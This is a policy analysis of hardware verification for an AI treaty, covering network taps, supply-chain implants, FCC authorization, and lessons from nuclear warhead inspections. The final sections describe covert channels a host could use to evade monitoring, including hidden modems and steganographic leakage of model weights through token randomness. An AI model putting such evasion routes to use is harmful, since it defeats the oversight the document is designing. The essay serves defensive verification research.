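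A state could take dozens of chips apart and still have no guarantee about the ones it uses. Harack and colleagues write that nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available protections for chip design and production and found that none is enough on its own.

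The main argument for separate devices such as taps and sensors is that they don't need the fastest chips, so states could make them with older, simpler manufacturing processes that both sides can oversee. States could also add them to existing data centers without replacing millions of AI chips.

Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and deploy verification devices in as little as several months of focused effort, which looks optimistic. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the specific research problems were receiving little or no work. Cankaya and colleagues have so far tested their tap only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, although other researchers have built hardware that rewrites traffic at that speed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's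 *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to publish its first design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow.

The number of devices also matters, because inspectors can examine each one more carefully when there are fewer. Putting a tap or sensor on every AI chip could require millions of devices, since Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. A design that taps only the data center's outside connections needs far fewer.

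### A Chinese-made tap in an American data center

Suppose the two countries sign an agreement and China asks to supply the taps for American data centers. The request is sensible, because an American-made tap could have a hidden function that conceals American violations. But the Americans would then have Chinese equipment attached to an AI company's network.

| | Crane spreader modem | Chinese-made network tap |
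|---|---|---|
| Origin | Possibly fitted in China, installer unknown | Known supplier, named in the agreement |
| Access | Computer controlling one crane's spreader | All traffic entering and leaving the data center |
| Outward connection | Mobile network, not known to have been live | Declared cable carrying hashes to the inspector |
| Updates | No public information | Only with both states' approval, if the agreement requires it |
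| Disclosure | Missing from the contract and the schematic | Design and purpose agreed in advance |

The tap's access looks more dangerous than the spreader modem's. The modem could at most have stopped one crane from lifting containers. The tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose would normally sit where the data center has already decrypted incoming traffic, so a malicious version could read customers' questions and the model's answers. It could also interrupt them, because the device rewrites parts of each message and controls when it leaves. A simpler tap uses a passive splitter, a piece of glass that sends part of the light in a cable down a second path. The splitter can't alter traffic, but whatever receives the second beam can still read it.

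The tap's origin is also more worrying than the cranes' in one respect, because the Chinese government would take a direct interest in the tap and would know which data center would receive it. American ports bought Chinese cranes mainly because they were cheap, and ZPMC had ordinary commercial reasons to sell them.

Both governments know about the tap, which is a great advantage because nobody would have to guess whether it was for maintenance, warranty data or sabotage. The Americans would have a complete design to compare with the finished device. They would also have a right to open it, whereas a port's warranty may forbid opening its equipment.

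A declared device could still contain parts that the declaration omits. For example, a Chinese supplier could hide a radio in a declared tap, and that radio would be an undisclosed component in the same sense as the crane modem.

Such a discovery would be much stronger evidence of bad intent than the crane modem was. The supplier could not plausibly say it had shipped its standard model or somebody had forgotten to update a drawing. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance that a supplier installs implants, and that inspectors would find an extra radio in 80% of such a supplier's devices. If strict joint controls cut the share of devices with an innocent extra radio from 20% to 0.1%, finding one would raise the chance of hostile intent to about 89% instead of 4%.

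### Could the tap legally enter the United States?

The proposed verification device, a network tap, could probably get FCC authorization today if neither its maker nor its chip suppliers were on the agency's Covered List. None of the product classes on the list includes network taps. The device handles traffic somewhat like a router, but the list's router entry covers only consumer models.

The tap would still need equipment authorization. According to *Covered List Roundup*, this requirement applies to virtually all products that emit radio energy, even unintentionally, and fast digital electronics generally do. A passive splitter has no electronics, so it would probably not need authorization by itself.

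A company on the list could not make the tap, and a tap from another maker could still be blocked because of its chips. Huawei's entry covers telecommunications equipment in general, so one Huawei processor would probably be enough to block the tap. Hikvision's entry is narrower but includes telecommunications equipment used for "other national security purposes", which could well describe a device for enforcing an AI treaty.

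The odd result is that a new Chinese-made tap for an AI data center could currently get ordinary authorization, while a new German-made solar inverter would need an exemption.

Foreign-made network taps could be added to the Covered List. The law behind the list particularly targets equipment that can redirect users' data or make it visible, and a network tap does this by design. If an executive-branch body decided that foreign-made taps were an unacceptable risk, the FCC would have to list them, perhaps as quickly as it listed inverters.

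The FCC's inverter notice of August 2026 describes two routes to an exemption, neither written for treaties. One is Conditional Approval, which requires moving production to the United States and would therefore remove China's reason for supplying the tap. The other is a finding by the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security that a whole class of devices poses no unacceptable risk. Such a finding exempted off-grid inverters.

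If the FCC listed network taps, a treaty would therefore need the second kind of exemption, covering all verification devices that follow the agreed design, wherever they are made. The negotiators should obtain it before production starts. They would also need an assurance that the Commerce Department would not use its separate powers to block the purchase.

The class exemption might not permit a Huawei chip, because the FCC's component rule applies separately and Huawei's entry has no Conditional Approval route. Changing that entry would probably require Congress, so agreeing on chips from other companies would be much easier.

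### Lessons from nuclear warheads

Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. To verify that a country is dismantling a nuclear warhead, inspectors need evidence that the object in a container is a warhead. But the warhead's design is secret, and revealing it to inspectors could help other countries build one. In a joint paper with Norway, the UK government (2010) wrote that the host would therefore have to manage inspectors' access carefully.

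In 2007, the two countries began jointly developing an "information barrier". As the Norwegian research institute NORSAR (2012) explains, such a device compares a measurement with criteria set in advance and shows inspectors only whether the object passed or failed. The secured cluster in the AI proposals would similarly test the host's data and report only the result.

The two countries also rehearsed inspections. In 2009, Norway played a fictional nuclear-armed state while British participants inspected the dismantling of its pretend weapon, and they swapped roles the following year. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) lists confidence in the verification process as a separate research area, alongside information barriers and managed access.

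The comparison is limited because Britain and Norway are allies and an information barrier checks only one property of one object. A network tap would have to run for years and process a huge amount of changing data. The methods nuclear experts developed for trusting equipment are still useful, but each would solve only part of the problem.

#### Joint design

If both sides design the device together, both have the full parts list and neither has to rely on the other's drawings. This would avoid the problem with the crane and the inverters, whose communication components were missing from the crane's schematic and the inverters' product documents.

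The British and Norwegian engineers tested their ideas on cobalt-60, a radioactive substitute for weapon material. According to the UK government, this let them discuss every technical problem freely. American and Chinese engineers could similarly develop a tap using a public AI model and made-up customer messages, so neither side would have to reveal secrets until the design was finished.

A reviewer can still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency subtly weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest requiring engineers to justify every design choice to the other side, which would make such a weakness harder to insert unnoticed.

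Openness also helps a host that wants to cheat, because its engineers would know what the tap cannot detect. And even if the joint design is perfect, the factory may not have followed it.

#### Random selection for teardown

Random selection addresses the risk of tampering at the factory. In one procedure proposed for nuclear measuring equipment, the two sides develop the equipment together and the host checks several copies. The inspectors then choose one copy at random to use during the visit and take at least one other home to examine. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares. Nobody knows beforehand how each copy will be used, so tampering with any of them risks discovery.

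Random sampling would improve on the Department of Energy's inverter tests, since the public doesn't know how the laboratories chose their 30 or so units. It works best against an attacker who needs to alter many devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in a thousand. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if an attacker had altered 1,000, but only about a 1% chance if the attacker had altered ten.

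Harack and colleagues warn that random inspection cannot guard against spying, because a single altered device in the right place could expose large amounts of secret data. If a data center had only a few taps, inspectors could examine all of them, though the ones in use would need gentler tests than a full teardown.

Random selection also covers only the period before installation. After a tap has handled real traffic, its memory may contain secrets, so the host would be unwilling to let a foreign inspector take it away. Baker and colleagues propose enclosures that reveal tampering, with regular checks on a random sample. The host's staff would accompany the inspectors, as they do in nuclear inspections.

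#### Equipment supplied by the host

The Americans could supply their own tap instead of using a Chinese-made one. This would remove the fear of a part hidden by a foreign supplier, but China would then have to worry that the American tap ignored some of the traffic or sent false hashes.

Harack and colleagues suggest installing two independently designed taps that should produce the same hashes. Only the host's tap would keep a copy of the data. If the two taps disagreed, a third from a neutral country could help show which was wrong.

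Cankaya and colleagues instead have the inspector supply the processor that computes the hashes and the host supply a device that controls when the hashes leave. Splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. Some steps need random numbers, which either side could manipulate to hide a message, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other made. This is the most promising answer to the supply-chain problem because it does not depend on finding every implant, but a hidden radio could still bypass the monitored cables.

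How a device responds when its duplicate parts produce different results matters as much as the duplication. Aarne and Petrie describe a security module with a processor from each side, which might lock the AI chip if the two results differed. A state could then stop its rival's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. If a mismatch only triggers an alarm and an inspection, this risk largely disappears, but a violation could continue until the inspectors arrive.

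#### One-way data links

Optical isolators, which block returning light, can make a cable physically one-way, so the tap can send hashes out but nobody can send commands back, and this doesn't rely on software. Connected inverters lack this protection because the ordinary internet link that carries their readings out can also bring commands in. A splitter on the cable also lets the host check that only the correct hashes leave.

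A narrow link also limits theft. If it carries one 32-byte hash a second, sending out a stolen one-terabyte model in pieces disguised as hashes would take about 990 years. An encryption key, however, can fit in a single hash. The host could prevent the theft of a key by holding each hash until its own computer has calculated the same one.

The tap might also signal by slightly changing the timing of the hashes, so the host controls when they leave. But neither a one-way cable nor a port's firewall can stop traffic sent by a hidden radio, so the host would have to shield the tap as well as inspect it.

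#### Sealed firmware

The two sides could store the tap's firmware in memory that nobody can rewrite, or make the tap accept an update only if both governments have signed it. Either method would stop the supplier from changing the device on its own, as Deye could with its inverters. Test results would also remain valid longer, since the firmware the inspectors examined would stay in place.

However, mistakes in permanent firmware can't be corrected electronically. Baker and colleagues cite a flaw in Apple's start-up code that the company could not patch because the factory had written the code permanently into the chip. Requiring two signatures allows repairs, but it lets either government delay one. If the Americans discovered that the tap was leaking data, they would want to disconnect it immediately, and China might suspect them of hiding a violation. The agreement would need a rule for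 such cases, perhaps that the data center also disconnects from the outside world until both sides have approved a repair.

The two sides would also need a way to check which firmware the tap is running. They could not rely on the tap's own report, so they would still have to inspect the hardware even if the firmware were sealed.

### The host could hide a modem too

Under an AI agreement, the inspector would also have to worry about what the host might have hidden. A network tap proves little if the data center has another way to send out its results. An American company could hide a cellular modem from Chinese inspectors, and at 10 megabits a second, the modem could send out a one-terabyte model in just over nine days.

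Harack and colleagues note that smaller electronics make hidden transmitters harder to rule out. Inspectors would have to establish that no other equipment in the building can transmit, and that nobody can bring in a transmitter later, perhaps with a small drone. They could examine the building and its equipment, then monitor the entrances with cameras and other sensors. Cankaya and colleagues add that data could also be sent out through the power lines or through changes in temperature.

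A dishonest host could even leak data through the monitored cable. AI models choose their words partly at random, and small differences between chips mean that re-running the work doesn't always produce the same text. A host could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits of secret data in each token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would largely prevent this, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent progress towards that.

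Both governments would therefore have to look for hidden channels: the host would search the verification devices, and the inspector would search the rest of the data center. Both would benefit from better methods for finding undisclosed radios. An American data center would also have to accept more intrusive searches than most American ports have made of their own cranes.
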